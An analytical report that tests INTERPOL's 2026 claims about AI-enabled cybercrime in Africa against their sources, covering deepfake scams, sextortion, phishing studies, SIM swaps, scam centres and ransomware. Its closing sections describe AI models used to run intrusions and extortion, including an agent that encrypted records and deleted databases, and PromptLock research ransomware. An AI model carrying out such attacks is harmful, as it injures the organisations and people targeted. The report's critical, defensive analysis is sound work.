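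The largest percentage increases often start from the smallest numbers of cases. In Sumsub's data, the Maldives had the biggest national rise in deepfakes, at 2,100%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfake-Powered Fraud Skyrockets Amid Identity Fraud Stagnation* (2025). TransUnion's *AI-Powered Fraud Is Reshaping Risk in Africa* reports a 1,200% rise in deepfake-enabled scams in South Africa, more than four times Sumsub's 269%. The companies may have used different periods or definitions, so neither figure reliably measures the rise in South Africa.

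Sumsub also surveyed the public. It says the survey covered just over 1,200 users in six parts of the world, so perhaps 200 were African. Sibanda reports that 91% of respondents in the region had some exposure to deepfakes, one in five had been direct targets, and 24% couldn't tell a deepfake from a real recording. The gap between 91% and one in five suggests that "exposure" mostly meant seeing deepfakes, which anyone with a social media account could have done.

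Smile ID, Sumsub and TransUnion all sell protection against the fraud they describe. Onukwue reports that Smile ID had raised about USD 30 million from investors by early 2025. Smile ID's 2026 report includes advertisements for its products. The company also says that nearly 90% of the suspected fraud it caught in 2025 came through its mobile software, which it urges clients to adopt. That share was 15% in 2023, and it may have risen simply because more clients were using the software.

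Still, these companies see millions of attempts that never reach the police, and both Smile ID and Sumsub published falling fraud rates, which don't help their sales. But each company uses its own definition of a deepfake, and outsiders can't examine the images. The companies count the attempts they stopped, so their data leave out the fakes that got through and the money victims lost.

African material sometimes includes global figures. Microsoft (2025) told African business leaders that AI-generated IDs had increased by 195%, but labelled this a worldwide figure. People also used those IDs to exploit free trials, which costs software companies money but is very different from stealing money from bank accounts.

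### The fake videos of Sudhir Ruparelia

The only specific deepfake case in the AI chapter of INTERPOL's report is the Ugandan investment video, which INTERPOL says caused losses of more than USD 2 million "before authorities intervened". The footnote identifies the man in the video as Sudhir Ruparelia, a billionaire who chairs the Ruparelia Group.

The video itself is well documented. Trumpet News' *Ugandan billionaire Sudhir Ruparelia targeted in AI-Generated fraud Scheme* (2025) reported on 2 April 2025 that the video imitated Sudhir Ruparelia's face and voice to endorse a platform promising high returns. Ruparelia said, "This is not me," and urged Ugandans not to believe it. Watchdog Uganda (2025) covered his warning the same day.

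The USD 2 million loss is much less certain. INTERPOL cites a CEO East Africa news article whose title refers to Ruparelia's warning about the scam ("Warns Public") but not to losses or a police case. If the article appeared with the other reports of his warning, it was probably too early for anyone to have totalled the victims' losses. INTERPOL doesn't say how many victims there were, which authority intervened or who calculated the total. Police may have given INTERPOL the figure directly, but without such a source it is unconfirmed.

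People continued to use Ruparelia's image despite any action the authorities took. In March 2026, Eagle Online's *IT IS A SCAM* (2026) described another AI-generated video of him promoting a platform called OredexiaMarket. The video's makers made it look like a news report and promised to improve household incomes. Ruparelia again denied any connection.

Similar videos have appeared in several Southern African countries. According to Smile ID's report, the central banks of South Africa, Zimbabwe and Zambia warned about scams that impersonated their governors. Moonstone's *Ramaphosa deepfake scam highlights rising threat of AI-driven investment fraud* reports that South Africa's financial regulator identified fake endorsements by President Cyril Ramaphosa, his deputy, a television presenter and the businessman Patrice Motsepe.

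*Katlego Maboe issues urgent warning against deepfake investment scam* (Cupido, 2026) describes a sponsored social media advert in which a fake version of Maboe, a South African presenter, says he invested R1,000, which supposedly grew to R55,000 on the first day and later to R300,000. A 5,400% return in a day is absurd, but a familiar face may persuade some viewers to believe it.

These warnings are good evidence that fraudsters regularly use fake videos of well-known Africans, but weaker evidence about harm, because a celebrity can recognise a fake without knowing whether anyone paid the fraudsters. Even if the USD 2 million figure is correct, it is only 0.4% of the USD 484 million that INTERPOL gives for all cybercrime losses.

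### Sextortion by mass email

INTERPOL titles its chapter on sextortion "AI-Powered Attack Methods Fuel Weaponized Content". It says the crime surged in 2025, "likely because of AI's ability to generate highly realistic synthetic media". It first cites 600,000 sextortion detections in Africa by the security company TrendAI.

Most of those detections had little to do with synthetic media. INTERPOL says the campaigns came mostly through Phorpiex, a botnet that sent mass emails threatening to release intimate content unless the recipient paid in cryptocurrency. The sender doesn't need an image, real or generated, because the same text can go to millions of people and a few may pay out of fear that a recording exists. Someone may have used a chatbot to write the text, but INTERPOL offers no evidence of this.

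The detections don't seem to count African victims either. INTERPOL says that 11% "originated" in Côte d'Ivoire, and elsewhere ranks the country third for "sextortion IP senders", with 64,111 detections. That is about 11% of 600,000, so the national shares probably show where the sending computers were. The owners of those computers often don't know about the emails, and both the person demanding money and the recipients could be on another continent.

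This also affects how to read South Africa's 30% share, or about 180,000 detections. INTERPOL's regional chapter refers to "sextortion with potential deepfake usage" originating there, based on TrendAI's data. The share more likely reflects a large number of infected computers in South Africa, or a large number that TrendAI can observe.

INTERPOL also says Mali had the most sextortion detections in West Africa, with 3,494, but Côte d'Ivoire, which is also in West Africa, had more than 18 times as many. The two figures seem to measure different things. The Malian figure may count emails received there, which would make it closer to a count of potential victims.

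Readers of the press coverage were unlikely to notice any of this. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that AI-generated deepfakes were fuelling sextortion and harassment, and gave the 600,000 figure in the next sentence without mentioning Phorpiex or mass email.

### Real and fabricated intimate images

Other offenders do have pictures of their victims. INTERPOL describes criminals who start a false relationship on Facebook, move to WhatsApp and record the victim during an explicit video call. They then demand payment by mobile money. The recording is real, so the offender doesn't need AI to make the threat, although a chatbot or a face swap could help win the victim's trust.

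INTERPOL notes that AI tools can produce explicit images from a single photograph. Someone whose ordinary photos are online can therefore become a victim of sextortion without ever having sent an intimate picture. Family, classmates or an employer may not realize that the image is fake, and many victims would pay to avoid having to convince them.

INTERPOL's evidence that this happens widely in Africa is thin. Its strongest claim concerns Ghana, where it says losses among "teen victims (18–24)" rose fivefold in 2025, largely because of deepfakes made from social media photos. Most people in that age group aren't teenagers. INTERPOL doesn't give the amounts lost or the number of cases, and its source is an article in the opinion section of the Ghanaian news site Graphic Online. The claim may be true, but it needs support from police or victim data.

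In the chapter's best-documented case, police in Côte d'Ivoire arrested four suspects over the 2022 sextortion of an American teenager. The headline of the Los Angeles Times article that INTERPOL cites links the blackmail to the teenager's suicide. INTERPOL doesn't mention AI in this case, and the crime took place three years before the surge that INTERPOL attributes to synthetic media.

INTERPOL also writes that Meta removed 635,000 Instagram and Facebook accounts in 2025 for exploiting children. The figure isn't specific to Africa. It comes from a company announcement about child safety on Meta's platforms in general, published in July, so it can't cover all of 2025. Accounts can exploit children in many ways besides blackmail, and the figure doesn't show how many of them used generated images.

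INTERPOL's survey can't supply the missing evidence because it doesn't separate sextortion from other harassment. INTERPOL also says most agencies lack units trained in deepfake forensics, so it's hard to see how they could have identified AI as the main cause of a surge.

Victims could supply much of the missing evidence. Unlike recipients of a phishing message, people who receive an intimate picture of themselves generally know whether it is real, because they know whether they posed for it. Police could ask each complainant whether the blackmailer showed them an image and, if so, whether it was real. Stigma would still keep many people from reporting, so an anonymous survey would probably give a better estimate than police files. INTERPOL cites no such survey from any African country.

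## AI in phishing, payment fraud and scam centres

AI has made convincing messages very easy to write, but a fraudster still has to collect the victim's money and keep it. That usually requires bank accounts, mobile wallets or cryptocurrency accounts in other people's names, and AI has changed this part of the crime much less. The best-known figure about AI phishing, a 54% click rate, matches the result of a 2024 experiment with 101 people, in which an email written by human experts did just as well.

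### A business email fraud, stage by stage

According to INTERPOL, a business email compromise (BEC) starts with a search for the employees who handle payroll or purchasing. An AI tool can run this search on thousands of companies at once. But a gang that hopes to steal several million dollars from one company gains little from the tool, because a theft that large justifies days of manual research.

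The gang then tries to get into an email account, either with a phishing message or with passwords leaked from other websites. AI can write the message, but guessing passwords doesn't require it. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* attributes more than 97% of attacks on user identities between April and June 2025 to password guessing. Microsoft also suggests that a 32% rise in such attacks in the first half of the year may reflect better lures written with AI. That is hard to reconcile with the 97%, since password guessing doesn't involve lures. Most guesses fail, though, so phishing probably accounts for a larger share of successful break-ins than of attempts.

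Once inside a mailbox, a fraudster can learn how the company approves payments, set up inbox rules that hide warnings, and reply within a real conversation about an invoice. INTERPOL writes that criminals now use AI to imitate an executive's tone, jargon and signature with "near-perfect fidelity", but cites no source or case for this. A chatbot given a hundred of a director's emails can produce a good imitation. But a fraudster who controls the mailbox has less need for it, because copying a genuine invoice and changing the account number may be enough.

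AI is probably more useful to fraudsters who never get into the company's email than to those who do. They write from a Gmail or Outlook address in the director's name, which avoids the filters that look for forged company addresses. They have no real conversation to copy, so they depend on being able to write convincingly, often in a second language.

At the payment stage, someone in the finance department has to approve a transfer or change a supplier's account details. A cloned voice on the phone could help persuade them. But requiring a second person to approve large transfers, or requiring staff to call the supplier on a number they already have, works equally well whether a person or a chatbot wrote the request.

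A money mule receives stolen money in their own account and passes it on, usually for a fee. INTERPOL says that gangs recruit mules through fake adverts for jobs such as "financial agent", and that many mules don't know they are laundering money. It cites a survey in which almost 77% of Africans exposed to fraud had heard of money muling, but only 12% understood the legal consequences or recognised it as a crime.

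AI can write the job adverts, and a synthetic identity may pass a bank's checks for opening an account. The gang still needs enough accounts to receive the money and has to move it on before the bank freezes the accounts. One large theft may need several accounts, because a sudden million-dollar deposit in a student's account looks suspicious.

Microsoft told African business leaders that business email compromise (BEC) made up 2% of the threats it observed but was the outcome of 21% of successful attacks, compared with 16% for ransomware. These percentages count attacks, so they don't show which kind cost the most money.

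### The Senegalese petroleum company

INTERPOL's main African example of business email compromise (BEC) is an attempt to steal USD 7.9 million from a petroleum company in Senegal. It came to light during Operation Sentinel, which INTERPOL coordinated in October and November 2025. According to INTERPOL's *574 arrests and USD 3 million recovered in coordinated cybercrime operation*, the fraudsters got into the company's internal email and impersonated executives to authorise a transfer, but the company detected the scheme. The Senegalese news site Seneweb gives the amount in local currency in *Attempted embezzlement of 4.85 billion FCFA*.

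The authorities stopped the transfer and froze the accounts that were to receive it, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Senegal thwarts cyberattack, saves $7.9 million in oil sector fraud attempt*. This blocked the fraud at the stage where AI helps least. A gang gains nothing from even a flawless email in the director's name if it can't get the money out of the receiving account.

None of these accounts of how the fraud worked mentions AI, and neither does the 2026 report's description of the case. The fraudsters may have used a chatbot to write the emails, but they were already inside the company's email system and could have copied the executives' style from real messages. In the paragraph right after the case, INTERPOL describes criminals sending AI-generated emails to finance departments, so readers could easily take the case as an example of this.

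INTERPOL also writes that the case revealed how criminals based in Africa defraud targets in Europe and North America, but the target in this case was a company in Senegal. The criminals or their accounts may have been abroad, but INTERPOL doesn't say where they were.

### Romance and investment scams

A romance scam usually involves more conversation than business email compromise, so AI can save the fraudster more work. In the version INTERPOL calls romance baiting, the fraudster starts a relationship and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment.

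1. **Finding victims.** The fraudster opens profiles on social media or dating sites. An image generator can supply a face that doesn't belong to anyone, so the victim can't find the original owner of the photos with an image search. Stolen photos still work on people who don't search.
2. **First contact.** Software can send the same greeting to thousands of people. AI can mention something from each person's profile, which may bring more replies.
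3. **Building trust.** The fraudster may write every day for weeks. A chatbot can remember a victim's family and work, answer at night and write in languages the gang doesn't speak. A face swap can help with video calls, but so can hiring a person who looks the part.
4. **Payment.** The victim sends a small amount to a fake trading platform and sees it grow. The profits are just numbers on a screen, so they don't require AI. A small successful withdrawal may persuade the victim to send much more.
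5. **Laundering.** Cryptocurrency lets the gang receive money without a bank account, but it usually has to turn the coins into ordinary money at some point. An exchange may ask for identification, so the gang needs a false identity, a mule or an exchange that doesn't check.

Investment scams that don't involve a romance replace the first three stages with adverts, a group chat or a friend's recommendation. The Zambian fraud that accounts for most of the 2025 loss total relied largely on advertising. AI would save less work in that kind of scam, since one advert can reach thousands of people.

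### Where the 54% click rate comes from

In November 2025, Microsoft told African business leaders that AI-enhanced phishing campaigns now achieve a 54% click rate, 4.5 times that of traditional methods, and could raise profits up to 50-fold. The press text gives no source for these numbers. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quotes the corresponding sentence from the full report, which compares the 54% rate with 12% for "standard attempts".

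The source is almost certainly *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which found click rates of 54% and 12%. Microsoft cites this study in its reference list for the 50-fold profit claim. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient, and language models are the software behind chatbots.

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and email lists at universities, and offered each a USD 5 gift card or donation. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

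| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to pass filters | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The numbers of people are inferred from the published percentages. The groups are so small that one person makes a large difference. The click rate for the AI emails would have been 3.5 times that for the spam if four people had clicked on the spam instead of three, and seven times if only two had. The 95% confidence interval for the AI emails' click rate runs from about 35% to 71%.

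The human experts' result shows that the 4.5 figure compares good phishing with bad phishing. Their email, identical for everyone in the group, offered students and researchers a place on an interdisciplinary project. PC Gamer's headline nevertheless contrasts AI phishing emails with "human ones". The study supports the narrower but still worrying conclusion that an automated system matched experts on this audience for about four cents per email.

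The study's conditions could have made its click rate higher or lower than in a real attack. Participants had given the researchers details that helped the AI tool find the right person online, and the lure, a research opportunity, suited them well. But only 60 of the 101 people clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have opened the email. The study measured clicks, and a person who clicks may still refuse to enter a password or pay.

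The experiment also used emails from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and current models write and research much better. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) appeared in a journal in June 2026, but it reports the same trial with the same 101 participants.

Microsoft's summaries are also inconsistent. One document describes the 54% as "a 4.5× increase", while a web page about the same report says AI-driven phishing is "three times more effective" than traditional campaigns. Neither figure measures phishing in Africa.

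### A larger trial in 2026

A much larger experiment found lower click rates and a smaller advantage for AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a university as part of its security training. They ran small AI models on their own hardware, starting with only each person's email address.

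| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the emails personalised by AI, calculated from emails sent rather than delivered. AI brought no advantage when everyone got the same message. It helped by making personalisation cheap, at about USD 0.03 per email. A phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each email got more than twice as many clicks per email as the AI, though this result comes from only 99 people.

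Even the advantage of personalisation may be smaller than it looks, because everyone who got a personalised email had some information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. Among the few hundred recipients of generic emails who had information online, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. The click rate for AI-personalised emails was somewhat less than double theirs. People with the longest profiles clicked only about half as often as the others. The AI tended to paraphrase long profiles into vaguer emails, and these people may also have been more careful.

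BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from one of the research institutes behind the study, argues that the true effect is probably larger because the models were simple and the employees had received training and a warning. This is reasonable, especially since criminals can now use far better models. But the researchers also made sure that the spam filter let their emails through, an advantage that real attackers don't have.

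Click rates vary widely between organisations. In their review of earlier work, Czybik and colleagues mention an experiment with 36,699 people in which AI-written emails got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. A single percentage for "AI phishing" therefore means little unless the reader also knows who received the emails, what they said and how they were filtered.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious people found AI-written and real phishing emails, rather than how often they clicked, because sending such emails to unsuspecting targets raised ethical concerns. These ratings can show that an email is believable, but people judging emails in a study pay more attention than people clearing an inbox at work.

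### The 50-fold profit and the cost of a victim

The 50-fold figure comes from a model of what a criminal might earn, since nobody in the experiment lost money. Heiding and colleagues assumed that each successful fraud brings in USD 136. They had no good data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used rates of 0.6% to 7.9% from legitimate online marketing.

The model has six scenarios, which combine three of these rates with American or Russian wages. Human experts make a profit in only one, with Russian wages and the highest payment rate. There they earn USD 6.10 per hour after subtracting the value of their time, and the automated system earns USD 338.60, about 55 times as much. The "up to 50 times" claim probably comes from this comparison.

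This is profit per hour of work. Under the same assumptions, profit per person targeted is less than twice as high with AI, at about USD 5.60 compared with USD 3.10 without it. The rest of the hourly advantage comes from targeting more people, because in the model each target takes one minute with AI and 30 minutes without it.

The 30-minute figure is also questionable, because the human experts in the experiment wrote one email for their whole group. If they had spent half an hour on it and sent it to 24 people, they would have earned about USD 270 per hour under the same assumptions, not far below the AI. Heiding and colleagues point out that one email won't suit a large and varied audience, so AI would still have an advantage there. They also estimate that building the system would take USD 16,120 worth of work, and that a criminal would need between 2,859 and 54,123 targets to recover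 that cost. Ready-made AI agents have probably reduced the cost since 2024.

The model leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, which the researchers acknowledge makes their profits too high. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a gang emails 10,000 people, 1,000 click, and 20 eventually lose USD 300 each. All the numbers in the table are invented:

| Cost | All by hand | AI writes the emails | AI also handles the chats |
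|---|---|---|---|
| Research and emails | USD 15,000 | USD 500 | USD 500 |
| Conversations with people who click | USD 3,000 | USD 3,000 | USD 300 |
| Mules and accounts | USD 1,200 | USD 1,200 | USD 1,200 |
| Total | USD 19,200 | USD 4,700 | USD 2,000 |
| Cost per victim | USD 960 | USD 235 | USD 100 |

With AI, the emails cost a thirtieth as much, but the cost per victim falls only to about a quarter of what it was. If chatbots also handle the conversations, and do so as well as people, money mules and accounts make up 60% of the remaining cost. Even so, the gang would make a profit of USD 200 per victim with full automation, whereas by hand it would lose USD 660 and so wouldn't attempt the fraud.

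The gang's growth then depends on how many mule accounts it can get. If it sends a million emails at the same success rate, it will have 2,000 victims. If each victim makes one payment and banks close each account after ten, the gang will need 200 accounts. This may be one reason why theft hasn't risen in proportion to the number of cheap phishing emails, though the figures would look the same if many thefts went unreported.

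Criminals may also have been slow to adopt the full method. A reader commenting on *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, an online summary of the 2024 experiment, asked why scammers weren't already exploiting the method to the maximum. The reply was that this was "just a matter of time".

Defenders can use the same technology. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the real rate of false alarms could have been as high as 15%, which would make an email filter unusable.

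### Mobile money fraud and SIM swaps

Mobile money fraud, the most widely reported fraud in INTERPOL's survey, needs little or no AI. Of the 36 countries, 35 (97%) reported it. INTERPOL calls it the "most prevalent scam" on this basis, but the figure doesn't measure how many people lose money to it.

Many of these frauds are simple. A caller pretends to work for the phone company and asks for a PIN, or a text message claims that someone has sent money by mistake and wants it back. AI could make the caller's voice or the wording more convincing, but there is little to improve in a short text message.

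A SIM swap takes more preparation. The fraudster collects the victim's name, phone number and identity details, often from a data breach, and persuades or bribes someone at the phone company to move the number to a new SIM card. The victim's phone loses its connection, and the fraudster receives the codes that banks and wallets send by text message, which can be used to reset passwords and empty the accounts. A forged ID or cloned voice might help deceive the phone company's staff, but the fraudster needs neither if an employee takes a bribe.

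INTERPOL says SIM swap fraud in Kenya rose by 327% in 2025. The title of the article it cites refers only to SIM swap fraud *investigations* at the phone company Safaricom. A 327% rise means more than four times as many investigations, but INTERPOL gives no starting number. Fraud probably increased, though Safaricom may also have investigated a larger share of complaints. INTERPOL doesn't attribute the rise to AI.

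The report is also inconsistent about the 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in Kenya. INTERPOL writes in one chapter that they were "issued" and in another that Kenya "detected" them. If the phone company caught many of the cards before anyone used them, that would help explain why the average loss was only about USD 31 per card.

Ordinary measures that don't depend on recognising AI can reduce this kind of fraud. INTERPOL reports that attempts in Tanzania fell by 19% after the authorities enforced SIM registration more strictly. The headline of the article it cites attributes the fall to better awareness and reporting instead, so the cause isn't certain.

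Loan fraud also works without advanced tools. In West and Central Africa, unlicensed apps offer small loans and collect the borrower's personal data. The operators then demand repayment at abusive rates, using automated calls and threats to expose the borrower publicly. Borrowers pay mainly because they fear that relatives or an employer will hear about the debt. Côte d'Ivoire shut down two such platforms, "Wave Prêt" and "Crédit Max". Companies have used recorded calls for decades, so the automated calls aren't evidence of AI.

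### Scam centres and forced labour

In INTERPOL's survey, 72% of countries reported scam centres, including the 14% that called them "slightly present". Small Wars Journal wrote that scam centres "operate in 72% of surveyed countries", which presents officials' perceptions as fact. INTERPOL itself gives the figure as "72 per cent of African countries", but the 26 countries that reported centres are 48% of its 54 African members. Some of the countries that didn't answer probably have centres too.

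INTERPOL doesn't say what respondents were supposed to count as a scam centre. An officer might include a rented house where eight friends run romance scams, a call centre with paid staff, or a guarded compound where workers can't leave. Only the last necessarily involves forced labour. The survey also doesn't give the number of centres, so one large site and fifty small ones could lead to the same answer.

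According to INTERPOL, scam centres are most concentrated in Southern and West Africa. These regions also supplied about 26 of the 36 answers. If INTERPOL simply counted the countries that reported centres, they would probably have come first even if centres were equally common everywhere.

Forced labour is a well-documented part of the scam industry in Southeast Asia, especially in Cambodia and Myanmar. Recruiters promise office jobs abroad, but gangs take the workers' passports and make them defraud strangers under threat of violence. INTERPOL similarly describes scam centres in Africa as facilities where people "are held against their will and forced to participate in fraud".

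INTERPOL's evidence that scam centres in Africa use trafficked workers is weak. The chapter on scams doesn't give a number of trafficked workers or describe a case of police freeing them from an African centre. It cites a threat report by SOCRadar, a cybersecurity company, for the link to trafficking, and an Al Jazeera article for the claim that the centres have supply chains for recruitment and money laundering. The article's title is about Nigerians who lost money in a Ponzi scheme. Police may know of cases that INTERPOL left out, and people in forced labour rarely have a chance to report it. But the 72% figure can't show how common coercion is, because the question was about the presence of centres.

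INTERPOL also says that scam operations use AI to create personalised lures, voice clones and fake testimonials. It does not name any centre where investigators found AI tools. AI companies may be able to detect such use, because dozens of accounts sending similar requests from one building would be easier to connect than accounts run by scattered individuals.

AI could affect forced labour in two opposite ways. If chatbots can hold most of the conversations, a gang needs fewer workers and has less reason to traffic them. But translation tools let a gang put people to work in languages they don't speak, so it can recruit from a wider group. Gangs can also combine chatbots with forced labour, using chatbots for the first messages and having people take over when a victim is ready to pay. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to interview former workers about what they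 did each day and how that changed when the gang introduced AI.

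## AI in ransomware and automated attacks

When INTERPOL announced its 2026 report, its cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, said AI is "automating every stage of a cyberattack", including reconnaissance (finding targets and their weak points), phishing, extortion and evasion of security software. The report contains almost the same sentence.

By August 2026, researchers had documented criminals outside Africa using AI for much of this work, and in one attack an AI agent did nearly all the technical work. But INTERPOL doesn't describe any ransomware attack in Africa in which investigators found that the attackers had used AI. The only AI-powered ransomware program it names and explains was a university research project.

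### Automation, machine learning and AI agents

Automation means that software carries out a task without a person doing each step. It doesn't require AI. For example, a program can try a list of passwords on thousands of accounts by following fixed instructions.

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of handwritten rules. Spam filters and chatbots rely on it. A criminal could train a program on past break-ins to predict which servers are easiest to attack.

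An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a computer's command line. The model writes a command, software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. This lets the agent deal with errors nobody planned for. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an analysis from the security company Bitdefender, Baciu calls an attack "AI-operated" if AI runs the break-in this way, "AI-generated" if a model wrote the malware, and "AI-assisted" if human developers used AI to work faster.

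Some of INTERPOL's evidence shows only automation. Citing data from Fortinet, INTERPOL writes that attackers' tools can scan "tens of thousands of systems per second" and use machine learning to find vulnerable ones. Scanning that fast doesn't require AI. ZMap, a free scanner that University of Michigan researchers released in 2013, can check more than a million internet addresses per second from one computer. The tools may well use machine learning, but INTERPOL doesn't explain how Fortinet established this. A company whose systems are scanned can measure the scan's speed and see what it looks for, but it usually can't tell how the attacker's software chose its targets.

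Botnets are also older than generative AI. Fortinet's chart of botnets detected in Africa in 2025 includes Andromeda and Mirai, which first appeared in 2011 and 2016. INTERPOL also cites hundreds of millions of intrusion attempts that Kenya's communications regulator reported between July and September 2025. Most involved guessing passwords or trying to exploit system flaws, and simple scripts can make that many attempts.

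INTERPOL adds that AI-driven malware can evade signature-based detection, which recognises malicious files by known patterns in their code. But in the early 1990s, virus writers were already making programs that changed their code with each infection, so malware that evades this kind of detection may not involve AI.

The AI chapter also includes a TrendAI diagram of how criminals could organise a system with separate agents for reconnaissance, phishing and fraud. INTERPOL doesn't name a gang that has built such a system.

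### PromptLock

INTERPOL's AI chapter describes PromptLock (misspelled "PrompLock") as an "emerging strain" of ransomware that writes, adapts and runs its own malicious code. Three pages later, INTERPOL correctly says that PromptLock "remains a concept created in academia".

The security company ESET (2025) found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs. PromptLock contained written instructions for a language model, which wrote the attack code while the program was running. OpenAI had released the model for anyone to download. ESET called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware, but said it had not seen it used in attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

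Researchers at New York University made PromptLock and uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. ESET added the program's academic origin to its own article on 3 September 2025. INTERPOL cites ESET's article for both of its descriptions of PromptLock and, judging by the date in its footnotes, consulted it in December. By then, the article already included the information that PromptLock was not a criminal strain.

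PromptLock automated only some stages of an attack, even in the laboratory. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes four phases: the program surveys a computer; picks out sensitive files; copies, encrypts or destroys them; and writes a ransom note tailored to the victim. The researchers assumed that the computer was already infected, and they left out phishing, spreading to other computers, hiding from security software, and ransom negotiations.

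The experiment still showed that freely available models could write working ransomware components without any trick to bypass their safeguards, although the models refused some requests. Raz also told CyberScoop that the program evaded all the major antivirus products. A new program usually has no known signature for these products to match, which makes the result less surprising.

### The "AI-driven" label for Qilin and Akira

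INTERPOL's executive summary says that "AI-driven" ransomware associated with the Qilin and Akira groups is increasingly targeting healthcare systems, power utilities and educational institutions. The summary gives no source for the label and doesn't explain what AI does in the ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the label in its list of the report's findings.

The rest of INTERPOL's report doesn't support the label either. The ransomware chapter links Akira to an attack on the Namibian company Paratus, and in the recommendations INTERPOL asks countries to share intelligence on Qilin, but neither passage mentions the groups using AI. The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper also counted Akira as an AI user, on weak evidence. INTERPOL doesn't cite that paper, so it may have taken the label from somewhere else.

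Both groups rent their ransomware to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins. An affiliate could use a chatbot to write phishing emails or sort stolen files without changing the ransomware. Such use may have been common by 2025, but it wouldn't make the ransomware AI-driven in the way PromptLock was.

Investigators could support calling a ransomware attack AI-enabled with a copy of the ransomware that contacts a language model while it runs. INTERPOL may have such evidence, but it hasn't published any. It says Operation Sentinel led to the decryption of six ransomware variants, so investigators have had some material to examine, but it doesn't say whether any of the six used AI.

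### Ransomware incidents in Africa

INTERPOL gives more detail about the damage from the main African incidents than about how the attackers got in:

| Target | Damage | Attacker | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African Weather Service, January 2025 | Corrupted weather data, disruption to aviation and shipping | Not named | Not given |
| Nigeria Customs Service, August 2025 | Cargo clearance stopped at major ports | Not named | Not given |
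| Uganda Electricity Transmission Company, August 2025 | Compromised monitoring systems for the power grid | Qilin, according to the entry INTERPOL cites | Not given |
| Paratus, Namibia, 2025 | Disrupted core network functions | Reportedly Akira | Not given |
| Namibia's national telecoms provider, December 2024 | About 500,000 records exposed | Linked to Hunters International | Open administrative portal or unpatched flaws |

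INTERPOL doesn't mention AI in its account of any of these incidents, and some of them may not have involved ransomware. INTERPOL calls the South African incident a "suspected attack", and the title of the article it cites refers only to a "cyber attack". For Nigeria, INTERPOL writes that a "ransomware variant" stopped the cargo but doesn't identify the variant, and the title of its source also mentions only a cyberattack.

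For the Ugandan incident, INTERPOL cites Ransomware.live, a website that collects gangs' claims about their victims. The entry, filed under Qilin, is evidence that the gang claimed the attack, but it does not show how the attackers got in, and gangs sometimes exaggerate what they have done. The Ugandan company may be the power utility INTERPOL had in mind when it described Qilin's ransomware as AI-driven. If so, readers could conclude that criminals used AI to attack Uganda's power grid, though INTERPOL offers only a gang's claim and an unsupported "AI-driven" label.

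The Namibian telecoms breach is the only one of the five for which INTERPOL gives a cause. INTERPOL blames unpatched vulnerabilities in one chapter and an administrative portal left open to the public internet in another. Its source for the portal is an article about the attack on a different company, Paratus. Attackers could have exploited either weakness without AI, and INTERPOL says the breach wasn't attributed to a sophisticated attack.

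Attackers may have used AI in some of these incidents without anyone noticing. To find out, investigators would need records of which commands the attackers ran and when. Such records provided much of the evidence of AI use in two attacks that security companies analysed in 2026.

### Criminals who used AI to break into systems

The strongest documented case from INTERPOL's survey year involved Anthropic's model Claude. In August 2025, the company revealed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services. According to CyberScoop, the criminal used Claude to look for weaknesses, collect passwords and get into networks. Claude also selected the data to steal and the wording of the extortion demands. OODA Loop's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* reports demands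 of more than USD 500,000.

Google's threat analysts have also seen AI-powered malware in real attacks, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, so criminals are already using PromptLock's basic idea of malware that relies on a language model to operate. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a ransomware-linked group that had scripts that seemed partly AI-generated and a lab for testing malware against security products.

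The most automated case is from mid-2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. The agent entered a server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note.

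Sysdig relied on more than 600 pieces of captured code because it couldn't see the model. Many contained comments explaining why the attacker was taking each step, which people rarely write in throwaway commands. After one failed login, the attacker worked out the cause and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. A person with a chatbot could have produced the comments but would have struggled to match that speed. An ordinary script could have responded that fast only if its author had foreseen that particular error.

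Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports Clark's explanation that a person still set up the servers and chose the victim. The password for the victim's database came from an earlier break-in, so the agent didn't have to find it.

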